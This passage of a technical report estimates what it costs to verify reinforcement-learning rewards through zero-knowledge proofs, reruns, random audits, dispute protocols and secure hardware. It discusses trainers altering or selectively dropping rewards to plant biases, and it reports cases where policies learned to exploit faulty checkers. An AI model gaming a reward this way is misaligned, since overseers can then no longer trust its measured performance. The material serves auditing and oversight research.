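Not every reward influences the update. Ring-lite's training method limits each update to 409,600 tokens and drops the rest. If that limit applies to the whole step and answers average 8,000 tokens, the trainer keeps only about 51 of the 8,192 rollouts. It computes each rollout's weight before dropping any tokens, so the weight of each kept rollout depends on all 16 rewards in its group. The trainer would therefore need to prove at most about 816 rewards, the number required if all 51 rollouts came from different groups. It would also have to prove that it chose those rollouts by a fixed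 rule, since otherwise it could drop any it didn't want to use. The estimates below ignore this reduction because many training methods use every rollout.

### How fast zkVMs prove ordinary code

In 2025, ZKsync, which develops software for Ethereum, reported that its zkVM Airbender proved 21.8 million cycles per second on one H100 before merging the segment proofs. Merging took about 60% of the total time and reduced the overall speed to 8.5 million cycles per second. In the same test, SP1 reached 3.45 million before merging and RISC Zero 1.1 million.

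The test program computed Fibonacci numbers by repeating a few additions in a loop. A Python interpreter does much more varied work, so CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors, is a better guide. Sun (2026), in *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*, reports 19.4 million cycles per second for CoreMark on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. A cluster of 64 cards reached 964 million, or about 15 million per card. The calculations below use the single-card figure because rollouts are independent and each card can prove its own share of them.

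More recent announcements give the time to prove an Ethereum block instead of a number of cycles. A new block appears every 12 seconds, and developers have been competing to prove blocks at that pace with less hardware:

| System | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube, first version | 200 RTX 4090s | 93% of blocks in under 12 seconds |
| SP1 Hypercube, later version | 16 RTX 5090s | 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds |
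| OpenVM 2.1 Preview, July 2026 | 4 RTX 5090s | 5.0 seconds on average |
| Airbender Prime, October 2026 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 99% of blocks within 10 seconds |

These results come from The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*, Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026). The single card in the last test sold for $13,250 in June, according to Liu's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250* (2026).

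Proofs of reward programs are unlikely to speed up as much. Much of the work in an Ethereum block is hashing and checking signatures, where precompiles help far more than they do with a Python interpreter. OpenVM's latest gain also came largely from executing the program faster before proving it, which helps when everyone is waiting for one block but matters less when thousands of short checks can run in parallel. None of these announcements gives the number of cycles in a block, so the block times cannot be converted into a speed for other programs.

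The published speeds for ordinary code have risen much less. OpenVM's speed of 19.4 million cycles per second in April 2026 was about twice its speed in January. It was also a little over twice Airbender's overall speed in 2025, though the two teams used different programs and cards.

Even an accurate count of cycles predicts proving time poorly. In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani timed individual Ethereum operations on four RTX 4090s. In SP1, each cycle took about 63 nanoseconds to prove for an operation that discards a value and about 930 for an elliptic curve addition, probably because one counted cycle represents more work in a precompile. Precompiles also differ between systems. For the same amount of gas, RISC Zero proved the hash function SHA-256 about ten times faster than SP1 did, but proved Keccak, another hash function, about 12 times more slowly.

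SP1 took 63 nanoseconds to prove each cycle on four cards, or about 4 million cycles per second per card, a fifth of OpenVM's speed on CoreMark. If a reward program were proved at that speed, the costs below would be five times as high. Oshitani found that proving time rose in proportion to cycles within any one operation, so a trainer could time proofs of a few hundred of its own checks and estimate the total from those.

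The speeds also depend on the level of security. Succinct points out that many zkVMs rely on mathematical conjectures that recent research has disproved in their most general form. Provers that stop relying on these conjectures may have to do more work. OpenVM already reaches 19.4 million cycles per second with 100 bits of security that does not depend on unproved conjectures.

### What it costs to prove a checker's rewards

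At 19.4 million cycles per second, a check of a billion cycles takes 51.5 seconds to prove. Proving one such check for each of 8.2 million rewards would take about 117,000 GPU-hours. If each check took ten million cycles, the total would be about 1,170 GPU-hours.

The Ring-lite team trained on 256 H800s, a version of the H100. At ten minutes per step, 1,000 steps would take about a week and use 42,700 GPU-hours. Proving the billion-cycle checks would take 2.7 times as many GPU-hours as the training, and proving the ten-million-cycle checks would take less than 3% as many. If each step took half an hour, both ratios would be a third as large.

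The number of cards needed to keep pace depends heavily on whether the prover has to match the sandbox's peak speed or the run's average:

| Cycles per check | Cards to match 8,000 checks a second | Cards to match 14 checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 412,000 | 700 |
| 100 million | 41,000 | 70 |
| 10 million | 4,100 | 7 |

Proving doesn't need to match the peak rate of rewards, which would be impractical for long checks. If the RTX PRO 6000 is as fast as the RTX 5090 at this work, the seven cards needed would cost about $93,000 at the price Liu reports.

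Slow programs can account for most of the average cycle count. Suppose 90% of rollouts need 100 million cycles and the other 10% reach the limit of 9 billion. The average is then 990 million cycles, and the slow tenth accounts for 91% of it. Lowering the limit to 1 billion reduces the average to 190 million and total proving time from 116,000 GPU-hours to about 22,000.

The Ring-lite team gives a reward of 1 only if a program passes every test, so the checker can stop at the first failure. If a program fails the third of 20 tests, proving the failure takes three test runs instead of 20. This saves the most work early in training, when most programs fail. It requires no extra trust as long as the checker always runs the committed tests in the same order.

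Very short checks have a different problem, because each proof has a fixed overhead. Airbender divides a run into chunks of about 4 million cycles, but a compiled math grader with a hashing precompile needs only about 230,000, or about a twentieth of a chunk. In Pi Squared's tests of proof checkers, even the smallest input took SP1 0.69 seconds on four cards. At that rate, 8,192 separate proofs would take more than an hour and a half.

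The trainer can avoid most of this overhead by running the grader on all 8,192 answers in one program and proving that program once. The program would take about 1.9 billion cycles, or 97 seconds of proving on one card. ZKsync's *Airbender Deep Dive* gives a limit of $2^{30}$ cycles, about 1.07 billion, for one proving run, so Airbender would need two. A single graphics card could then prove the math rewards of a Ring-lite-sized training run as fast as they were assigned, and it would be idle most of the time.

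### What it costs to prove neural scores

The time needed to prove a reward model's score depends on the model's size and the length of the text. VRMaaS needs 206 seconds of A100 time to prove one score from an 8-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. At that rate, proving 8.2 million rewards would take about 469,000 GPU-hours, 11 times as many as the training used. Liao and colleagues recommend their system for delayed audits and payments, not for proving every score during training.

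FlashProve would be much faster if it could handle reward models at the speed Razzaq reports, 9.3 seconds per 1,024-token text. Proving the rewards for the whole run would then take about 21,000 GPU-hours, half as many as the training. The machine-checked proof of zero knowledge covers only proving requests one at a time, which would raise the total to about 132,000 GPU-hours.

Solberg adds a restriction on how often FlashProve can reuse one commitment to the weights, which can cover at most 688,127 batches. With 24 scores per batch, one commitment covers 16.5 million scores, twice what this run needs. A trainer proving one score at a time would use up a commitment in 84 steps and need 12 for the full run. Each would take about 39 minutes to compute, and the trainer would have to show that all 12 contain the same weights.

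Both systems' measurements used short texts, but Ring-lite allowed up to 24,576 tokens for a prompt and answer together, and later 32,768. Solberg measured longer texts with Sable, which does not hide the weights. Proving took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384 with a 32-billion-parameter model. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of the work. Processing four 4,096-token texts together reduced the time to 63 seconds each, so a trainer with thousands of rollouts waiting could save time by proving them in batches.

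How much proving adds to a training run's computation depends mainly on the share used for scoring. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on the same text, and Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At a 50-fold overhead, proving stays below a tenth of the training computation only if scoring takes less than 0.2% of it. This condition is easier to meet with a small reward model and a large policy. A reward model as large as the policy, such as DeepSeek's, is unlikely to meet it if it scores every rollout.

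But many runs need neural scores for only some of their rewards. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards in the last 400 steps of R1's training. If each of those steps had 512 rollouts, the trainer would have at most 205,000 neural scores to prove. At 9.3 seconds each, the proofs would take about 530 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's reward model is larger than the one Anthropic tested, and the answers it scores are often longer, so the proofs could take many times longer than that, but they would still take far less GPU time than proving 8.2 million scores.

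### Which cases are affordable

Solberg prices a 92.5-second proof at 6.4 cents, which implies about $2.50 per GPU-hour. The table uses that rate for every card and compares each case with the 42,700 GPU-hours of training, which would cost about $107,000. It labels a case affordable if proving takes less than a tenth of the training's GPU-hours and borderline if it takes up to half.

| Reward | Time per proof | GPU-hours for 8.2 million | Cost | Multiple of training | Affordable? |
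|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled math grader, 230,000 cycles, proved in batches | 0.01 s | 27 | $70 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Short compiled test, 10 million cycles | 0.5 s | 1,170 | $2,900 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Short Python test, 100 million cycles | 5.2 s | 11,700 | $29,000 | 0.27 | Borderline |
| Long Python test, 1 billion cycles | 52 s | 117,000 | $293,000 | 2.7 | No |
| Agent task in an emulated computer, 2 trillion cycles | 29 hours | 235 million | $590 million | 5,500 | No |
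| Reward model at FlashProve's speed, 1,024 tokens | 9.3 s | 21,000 | $53,000 | 0.5 | Borderline |
| Generative judge at FlashProve's speed, 3,000 tokens | 27 s | 62,000 | $155,000 | 1.5 | No |
| VRMaaS, 1B model, 256 tokens | 50 s | 113,000 | $283,000 | 2.7 | No |
| Sable, 32B model, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 210,000 | $526,000 | 4.9 | No |
| VRMaaS, 8B model, 512 tokens | 206 s | 469,000 | $1.2 million | 11 | No |

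The cycle counts are estimates, and GPU-hours on different cards aren't directly comparable. Consumer cards can be much cheaper. Sun reports that proving an Ethereum block on 16 RTX 5090s takes an average of 4.4 seconds and costs about one cent, which works out to roughly 50 cents per GPU-hour. At that price, proving the long Python tests would cost about $60,000, less than the training. A laboratory that cares more about money than computing power might therefore accept some of the cases the table rules out. Proving the agent tasks would still be too expensive at any plausible price.

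### Proving during or after training

The trainer can generate the proofs after the policy's update, but must commit to each step's rollouts and rewards before it. The trainer must also fix the reward function and hidden tests in advance. A Merkle tree reduces each step's rollouts and rewards to one digest, typically of 32 bytes, so the trainer would publish only 32 kilobytes over 1,000 steps.

The trainer also has to keep the data behind those digests. At four bytes per token, 8.2 million rollouts at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Agent tasks may need more storage if the reward depends on the state of a whole machine.

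The processors used for training could make the proofs afterwards. If each of Ring-lite's 256 H800s matched Airbender's overall speed on an H100, proving the ten-million-cycle checks would take about ten hours. The 100-million-cycle checks would take a little over four days and the billion-cycle checks about six weeks. Proving after training does not reduce the total work, so a laboratory would have to postpone its next run or buy more hardware. Some of the proving could be done during training, since the Ring-lite team found that batches of short answers leave processors underused. However, the policy's weights may not leave enough memory for a prover.

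Early proofs can catch mistakes before they affect many later steps. Suppose a bug causes a reward to fail its proof a day after the update that used it. If each step takes ten minutes, the policy has by then gone through 144 more steps, all influenced by the bad reward. The trainer may have to return to a saved copy of the policy and repeat them. If the proofs come after the whole run, the trainer may have to repeat almost all of it. The trainer could reduce this risk by proving a few rewards from each step immediately and the rest later.

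For an outside auditor, the deadline depends on what the proofs are for. A regulator could require all of them before the company releases the model, and a delay of several days would then do little harm. In decentralised training, the organiser could withhold each participant's payment until the proof arrives.

Continuous proving already works on a smaller scale. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a test on an Ethereum trial network in which 16 RTX 5090s produced more than 36,000 block proofs with OpenVM. A trainer proving each reward separately would have to produce that many proofs in less than five training steps the size of Ring-lite's, though most of them would cover much less computation than a block proof.

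The auditor has to keep up too. FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB each, so 8.2 million scores would produce about 154 terabytes of proofs. Sable's proofs for 4,096-token texts would take up more than a petabyte, and checking them at 19 seconds each would take 1,000 processor cores about 43 hours. Zero-knowledge virtual machines largely avoid this problem because they can merge proofs. OpenVM's final proofs are under 300 kilobytes, so one proof per step would total less than 300 megabytes for the whole run. Solberg plans to compress Sable's proofs in a similar way, by proving that the verifier accepted them, but has so far built only part of that system.

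## Is there a cheaper way to check rewards than proving every one?

An auditor who is allowed to see the data can usually check a reward by recomputing it. Ring-lite's sandbox handles 8,000 programming checks a second, so it could repeat 8.2 million in about 17 minutes. If each check ran a billion instructions, they would take about 760 hours on one processor core, or half a day on a 64-core server. Proving them would take about 117,000 GPU-hours. For rewards like these, a proof is worth producing only if something prevents the auditor from rerunning the program.

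### Rerunning everything

The auditor needs the rollouts, the reward program and any hidden data, such as tests. Before running anything, the auditor checks that this material matches the commitments the trainer published during training. Otherwise, the trainer could hand over an altered copy.

Other rewards take longer to recompute. Recomputing 8.2 million agent rewards would take about 48,000 container-hours at the 21 seconds per test run that Ding and colleagues measured. Recomputing a reward model's scores takes as much computation as producing them the first time, but FlashProve would need 70 to 95 times as much to prove them.

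The repeated computation also has to give the same number, which floating-point rounding can prevent. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different processors give identical results. In a matrix product, only the terms within each entry have to be added in a fixed order, so the entries can still be computed in parallel. RepOps roughly doubled the time an A100 GPU took to run an 8-billion-parameter model. It supports only 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, while large models usually run in 16 bits on several.

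Rerunning fails when the auditor isn't allowed to see the data. The trainer may need to withhold it because a leak would make the tests worthless, or because the rollouts contain customers' data or reasoning that a competitor could train on. Rival states are unlikely to show each other their models. *Train What You Deploy* (Li et al.) hides tests from the policy, but the trainer can still give the auditor a copy. A rerun also requires everyone else to trust the auditor's report, whereas anyone can check a published proof.

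Some verifiers, such as smart contracts, have too little computing power to run a reward model. Arun and colleagues point out that Ethereum's virtual machine has no native floating-point arithmetic. Sometimes the verifier has no reward specification to rerun. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically publish the policy and its training data, but no faithful, runnable specification of the reward.

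### Checking a random sample

The auditor can also check only $k$ rewards, chosen at random. If the trainer has altered a fraction $p$ of all rewards, the sample contains at least one altered reward with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For a run with 8.2 million rewards, this gives the following sample sizes. The proving times assume FlashProve's speed of 9.3 seconds per score:

| Altered rewards | Share | Samples for a 95% chance of detection | Time to prove those samples on one H100 | Samples for a miss probability of about $10^{-20}$ |
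|---|---|---|---|---|
| 820,000 | 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes | 437 |
| 82,000 | 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 4,605 |
| 8,200 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 46,052 |
| 100 | 0.0012% | 245,000 | 26 days | 3.8 million |

Widespread tampering takes very little compute to catch. Detecting changes to 100 rewards requires 3% of all the proofs, which would take 26 days on one H100, or about 1.5% of the GPU-hours used in training. A sample of that size from the billion-cycle Python tests would take about 3,500 GPU-hours to prove, or 8% of the training total. Agent tasks would still take a lot of compute to check, since even 299 proofs of emulated test runs would need about 8,600 GPU-hours, a fifth of the training total.

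Nobody knows how few altered rewards could do harm. Plesner and colleagues tested whether a rubric judge's agreement with a stronger judge predicts how well the trained policy performs, but they did not examine which errors cause which outcomes. Their finding that cheap judges are good enough is therefore weak evidence about what 100 alterations would do if a trainer chose them for their effect.

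An auditor who suspects a particular kind of tampering can sample more heavily from the rollouts where it would occur. If all 100 altered rewards belong to a topic with 20,000 rollouts, 598 samples from that topic give a 95% chance of detection. This works only if the auditor guesses the right topic and can tell which rollouts belong to it.

The trainer must commit to every reward before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The auditor also has to supply the randomness used to choose the sample, as it does for a generative judge. If the trainer could redraw the sample, then even with a 95% chance of detection each time, it would need only about 20 attempts on average to get a sample with no altered rewards. A missing answer has to count as a failed check, so the trainer must keep the data behind every reward.

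The formula assumes that honest rewards always pass the check, but in agent tasks they sometimes fail. Rerunning 245,000 of these tasks would catch about three of the 100 altered rewards. At the rates Ding and colleagues found, 250 to 2,900 honest rewards would also fail, and the auditor would have to investigate each failure to tell which rewards had been altered.

The formula also assumes that a check always exposes an altered reward. If it does so only with probability $q$, the chance of detection falls to $1 - (1 - pq)^k$. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to audit commercial language models. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then demands evidence that the promised model would have given nearly the same probabilities to the words in the reply. With $p$ at 10% and $q$ at 1%, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching a dishonest provider. In the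 paper's tests, $q$ was at least 1.3% when the provider used lower-precision 8-bit arithmetic and over 40% when it substituted a smaller model. Recording the data for possible audits slowed the service by 1% or less.

Guo and colleagues assume cheating on at least 10% of requests because a provider that cheats to save money gains little by doing it rarely. A trainer that wants to plant a bias doesn't have that reason to cheat often. If the trainer altered 100 rewards and $q$ were 1%, the auditor would need about 25 million samples, three times the total number of rewards. To detect rare tampering, the auditor needs to check each sampled reward exactly.

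### Sampling inside the computation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed an audit of pre-training that samples individual numbers from randomly chosen training steps. In every step, the trainer hashes six arrays of intermediate values per layer and adds the digests to a chain. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the random number that selects a step, an array and some of its entries. The trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step and supplies the values. A zkVM checks that these values match the digests and recomputes the selected entries.

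The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the graphics processors performed. Freivalds' check does not work for this arithmetic, because $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ round at different points and can differ even when the product is correct. The zkVM repeats every multiplication and addition used to compute each selected entry, with a precompile that needs about 90 equations per multiplication and addition. Checking the whole product of a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix and a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix this way would take about $5 \times 10^{13}$ equations, while checking 4,605 of its entries takes about $7 \times 10^9$. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that this sample misses all of them is about $10^{-20}$.

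The auditor also needs independent evidence of the run, because a trainer could commit to a consistent record of one that never took place. The design therefore includes devices that hash the traffic between the trainer's machines.

For a $100 million run with a 405-billion-parameter model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a single operation would cost about $12 and a full training step about $14,000. They suggest proving 10,000 single operations, 600 larger pieces and ten full steps, for a total of $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget. The changes to the training would cost more, between 2% and 10%, mainly because deterministic software is slower. They measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2%, but on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s. They calculated the proving costs from assumed speeds and equation counts. When they published the design in June 2026, nobody had proved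 the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic.

Sampling individual entries is a poor way to check a reward model's score, even though the score needs only a forward pass and the trainer would not have to convert the network to integers. For a 1,000-token text and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the last layer's output has about 4 million entries, but the score depends only on the 4,096 that belong to the last token. A trainer could shift the score by changing one of these by a large amount, and 4,605 random samples would include the changed entry only about 0.1% of the time. Checking all of the last token's entries would not solve the problem, because the trainer could make the change in an earlier layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest exploitable share of wrong entries as an open problem. For rewards, it is safer to choose scores at random and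 prove each chosen score completely, because a sumcheck proof catches even one wrong entry.

### Checking an answer instead of repeating the search

Some rewards take a long search to compute but have a certificate, a piece of evidence that is quick to check. For example, if the task is to factor 8,051, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer without a search. Lean's kernel can likewise check a finished proof without repeating the tactics that found it.

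Solving a satisfiability problem means finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a set of conditions hold. For example, the conditions "a or b", "not a, or c" and "not b, or not c" all hold when a and c are true and b is false, and checking this takes three steps. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, but a proposed solution is still quick to check. Showing that no solution exists requires a different certificate, a chain of logical steps ending in a contradiction, which can be extremely long.

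A compiled math grader could use the random-point test for algebraic answers, which also avoids a search because the grader does not have to rearrange one expression into the other. For polynomials of degree 20 or less and a prime near $2^{61}$, a wrong answer passes a single test with probability about $10^{-17}$, as long as someone other than the trainer picks the point after the trainer has committed to the rollout.

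A single failed unit test certifies a reward of 0, so the trainer can prove that reward by running only that test, instead of running the tests in order until the first failure.

In program verification, a certificate could save a lot of searching. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run that made an estimated 199,662 calls to Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct. A trainer that kept the solver's proof from each successful call as a certificate would not have to repeat the search. But that run also gave partial credit to programs that compiled without passing verification, so the trainer would have to prove compilation as well.

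Failed searches are harder to certify. If the solver runs out of time, there may be no evidence that the program is wrong. A trainer could also hide a certificate and report a reward of 0 for a correct rollout. Requiring the policy to include the certificate in its rollout solves both problems. The reward then depends only on whether the committed text contains a valid certificate, as it does when a policy writes complete Lean proof terms.

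Checking a certificate doesn't require trusting whoever found it. The certificate may reveal the answer, but the trainer can check it inside a zero-knowledge proof if the answer must stay secret.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Refereed delegation, a method from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, settles disputes between two parties who run the same program on the same input and get different rewards. It works by finding the first step at which their runs diverged. Each party gives a referee a digest of the program's state halfway through the run. If the digests match, the runs diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. Repeating this halving thirty times narrows a billion instructions to one, which the referee executes. The referee reaches the right result as long as one party is honest, but if both report the same false reward, there is no dispute and the false reward is accepted.

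This makes agent tasks much more practical to check. Emulating a test run of 2 trillion instructions takes one processor core about 11 minutes, while proving it takes 29 GPU-hours. Settling a dispute about the run takes 41 halvings, plus some rerunning to produce the digests. Both parties have to use the same deterministic emulator.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks, including their training, so it could also settle disputes about how a trainer made its reward model. The referee first finds the training step where the two parties diverged, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix product. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the parties save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute.

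Two parties running an 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps do about four times the work of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compared this kind of overhead with cryptographic proofs that took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. FlashProve has since reduced the overhead of proofs to less than 100 times for inference, so disputes have lost much of their advantage over proofs for reward models.

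In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) avoid the slowdown of RepOps by accepting small differences between results. They measured how much each operation's results vary between four types of graphics card and set limits accordingly. A result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period. When challenges split the computation in two each round, they took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once. For the last remaining operation, the challenger can rely on worst-case rounding limits or ask a committee to vote using the tighter measured limits.

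The team then attacked its own system by adding small errors throughout a model to change its output. No attack succeeded under the measured limits, but up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter language model succeeded under the worst-case limits the system normally uses. The tests did not include reward models, which may be easier to exploit, since GRPO can magnify tiny differences between scores.

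Disputes only work if someone checks the results. Yao and colleagues therefore combine voluntary challenges with random audits and require a deposit from the worker who runs the model. If 5% of results are checked and cheating on one saves the worker $1, the penalty must be more than $20 to make cheating unprofitable. This can deter a worker who cheats for money, but a laboratory or state may value a planted bias more than any deposit. The challenger must also see the weights, the rollout and any hidden tests, so disputes do not help when these are secret.

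### Hardware that signs what it ran

The secure hardware that can support a training log can also protect the data behind a reward, without a cryptographic proof of the computation. The processor has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's operating system cannot read. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the key that signs the processor's report traces back to the manufacturer.

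*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this for safety tests. A company loads its model into the sealed area, an auditor loads the test program and data, and the hardware signs the result. Neither side has to show the other what it loaded. For a reward, the signed report would contain the score and the commitments to the prompt, the rollout, the reward function and the hidden data.

This method works for almost any reward because the sealed area can run ordinary software. The trainer does not have to convert a reward model to integers or rewrite a Python grader. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on an H100, far less than FlashProve's overhead.

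As with a training log, the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and design, and anyone who extracts a signing key can forge any number of rewards. Yao and colleagues also warn of side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a processor's power use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the small number of chip makers a serious weakness for international agreements, since a state would have to trust a firm in another country. They estimate that developing and installing chips designed for verification would take six to ten years, compared with about three years for a first version of their own system.

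Even with a signature, the trainer can rerun an unstable test until it passes, so the hardware should keep a running count of attempts. A company that sells judge verdicts should do the same.

### Trusted reruns in decentralised training

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python problems. Volunteers' computers did most of the work by generating the rollouts, while the company's own cluster updated the policy. Trusted machines called validators checked what the volunteers sent.

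The main check showed whether a volunteer had used the right policy. Each machine committed to some of the model's internal values as it generated text. A validator could then run the finished text through the model in one pass and compare the values, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Validators checked random subsets of the submissions, usually within a minute. They also confirmed that a volunteer had answered the assigned problems instead of choosing easy ones, and had not stopped a rollout early to save computing time. A volunteer whose submission failed lost their deposit and their place in the run.

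The rewards had much less protection. Volunteers' machines ran the policy's code and reported the rewards, along with the weights that GRPO computed from them. The only listed check on these numbers was whether they fell within set bounds. In a group with one right answer, a volunteer could move the reward of 1 to a wrong answer and recompute the weights. The numbers would remain within bounds, and the rollouts would still have come from the right policy.

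The validators could have closed this gap by rerunning the checks. Each round produced 4,096 rollouts. If each check took a billion instructions, one processor core could recompute the round's rewards in about 23 minutes. The training cluster took about 22 minutes to process a round in the shorter of the two main experiments, so two cores would have been enough to keep up. Prime Intellect already had the tests and reference answers, so it needed no cryptographic proof.

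Grail, a newer decentralised platform, also checks which model generated a rollout. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), grail's validators compare a short fingerprint of the model's internal values for each token. This comparison does not show whether a reward is correct, so someone still has to compute or recompute the reward on a trusted machine.

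Trusted reruns protect the organiser from the volunteers, but they protect an outsider who distrusts the organiser only if the organiser also publishes the rollouts and rewards so that the outsider can repeat the checks.

### Which method fits which reward

An auditor who may see everything should usually rerun all the math and code rewards and a random sample of the more expensive ones. If the data must stay secret, proving a random sample makes reward models affordable. Compiled math graders and short compiled tests are cheap enough to prove in full, so a trainer facing a hostile auditor has little reason to rely on sampling. The cheaper methods suit the following cases:

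| Method | Kind of reward | Level of distrust it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning everything | Math graders, unit tests and formal proofs | The auditor distrusts the trainer but may see all the data |
| Rerunning a random sample | Reward models and repeatable agent tasks | The same, if harmful tampering would have to be widespread |
| Proving a random sample | Reward models and longer Python tests | Rival companies or states with secret data, if the sample is large enough for the tampering they fear |
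| Checking certificates | Formal proofs, algebra and failed unit tests | Any level, with a zero-knowledge proof if the answer is secret |
| Dispute protocols | Agent tasks in a deterministic emulator and open reward models | Several parties distrust one another, but at least one is honest and all may see the data |
| Secure hardware | Almost any reward, including generative judges | Companies that keep secrets from each other but trust the same chip maker |
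| Trusted reruns by the organiser | Math and code in decentralised training | The organiser distrusts the volunteers, and everyone else trusts the organiser |

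## What does a valid reward proof leave unproved?

A valid proof shows that a committed reward function gave a committed rollout a certain reward. The policy can still learn the wrong thing. The function may reward wrong answers, and the trainer may train on only some of the rewards or may have chosen the function after seeing the results. The proof system may also have a bug that lets the trainer prove a false reward. Rerunning the reward function instead of relying on a proof avoids only the risk of such a bug.

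### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Suppose a programming task is to find the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts from zero and keeps any larger number it finds passes all the tests, but it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The trainer can produce a valid proof that this program earned a reward of 1, even though the program is incorrect.

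Such gaps are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, which found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then tested how these gaps affect training. In the main experiment, Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems. One version's rewards came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Both versions used the same settings, the same five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in writing before collecting the data.

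Training with the larger test set made little difference to what the model learned. On new problems scored with the larger set, the model trained on it finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence, and the limit in the written plan was 1.5. But the original tests had rewarded many wrong programs, which raised the measured reward by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them. The shares for two other models were 45% and 63%.

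This result seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiment in which a policy learned to exploit one faulty rule and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The results probably differ because the experiments involved different kinds of error. In the arithmetic experiment, a single pattern earned the reward on every problem. In Zhang's experiment, each mistake passed the weak tests of one problem, so learning it did not help on others. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, even in a follow-up twice as long. Larger models might still find patterns that these small ones missed, and a dishonest trainer could design its checker to reward a general pattern.

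A search can quickly find a general pattern that a faulty checker wrongly rewards. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote two checkers each for math answers, commands to other software, and code, one with typical programming mistakes and one stricter. Ray then used fuzzing to generate wrong answers automatically. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. A simple search procedure given only the faulty math checker's rewards reached an average reward of 0.97, although the strict checker accepted only 15% of its answers.

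Those rates are for mistakes that Ray planted, so they don't measure how often real checkers fail. Ray also ran some of the math cases through Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's stricter standard. All ten involved the same disagreement about what counts as a final answer. A stricter grader accepted none of the 60, but it could not read 24% of all inputs, compared with 10% for Math-Verify.

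A commitment helps with faulty checkers because it locks in one version that other people can test. Zhang found that a measurement that takes little compute can predict, before training, which problems will produce false rewards. It samples 16 answers to each problem from the model before this training and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. The ranking of problems by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards during training.

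An auditor can run a similar test even if the trainer's tests are secret. The auditor writes the answers, and the trainer proves the reward that the committed checker gives each one. Testing 16 answers for each of Ring-lite's 14,000 programming problems would require 224,000 proofs, which would take about 32 GPU-hours at ten million cycles per check. The auditor also needs a way to recognise wrong answers, such as a second set of tests. The trainer may want to limit how many answers the auditor submits, because each result reveals a little about the hidden tests. Reward models are harder to test this way because most of their prompts have no definite right score.

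If someone finds a mistake in the checker after training, they can use the stored rollouts to count the rewards it affected. Without a commitment, the trainer could claim to have used a different version of the checker.

### Valid proofs of selected rewards

A trainer can also steer the policy by choosing which correctly computed rewards to use. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. Four of them name a certain company, four do not, and half of each set are right. GRPO gives the following weights before and after the trainer drops four answers:

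| Answers | Names the company | Reward | Weight with all eight | Weight after dropping four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | −1 | Dropped |
| 2 | No | 1 | +1 | Dropped |
| 2 | No | 0 | −1 | −1 |

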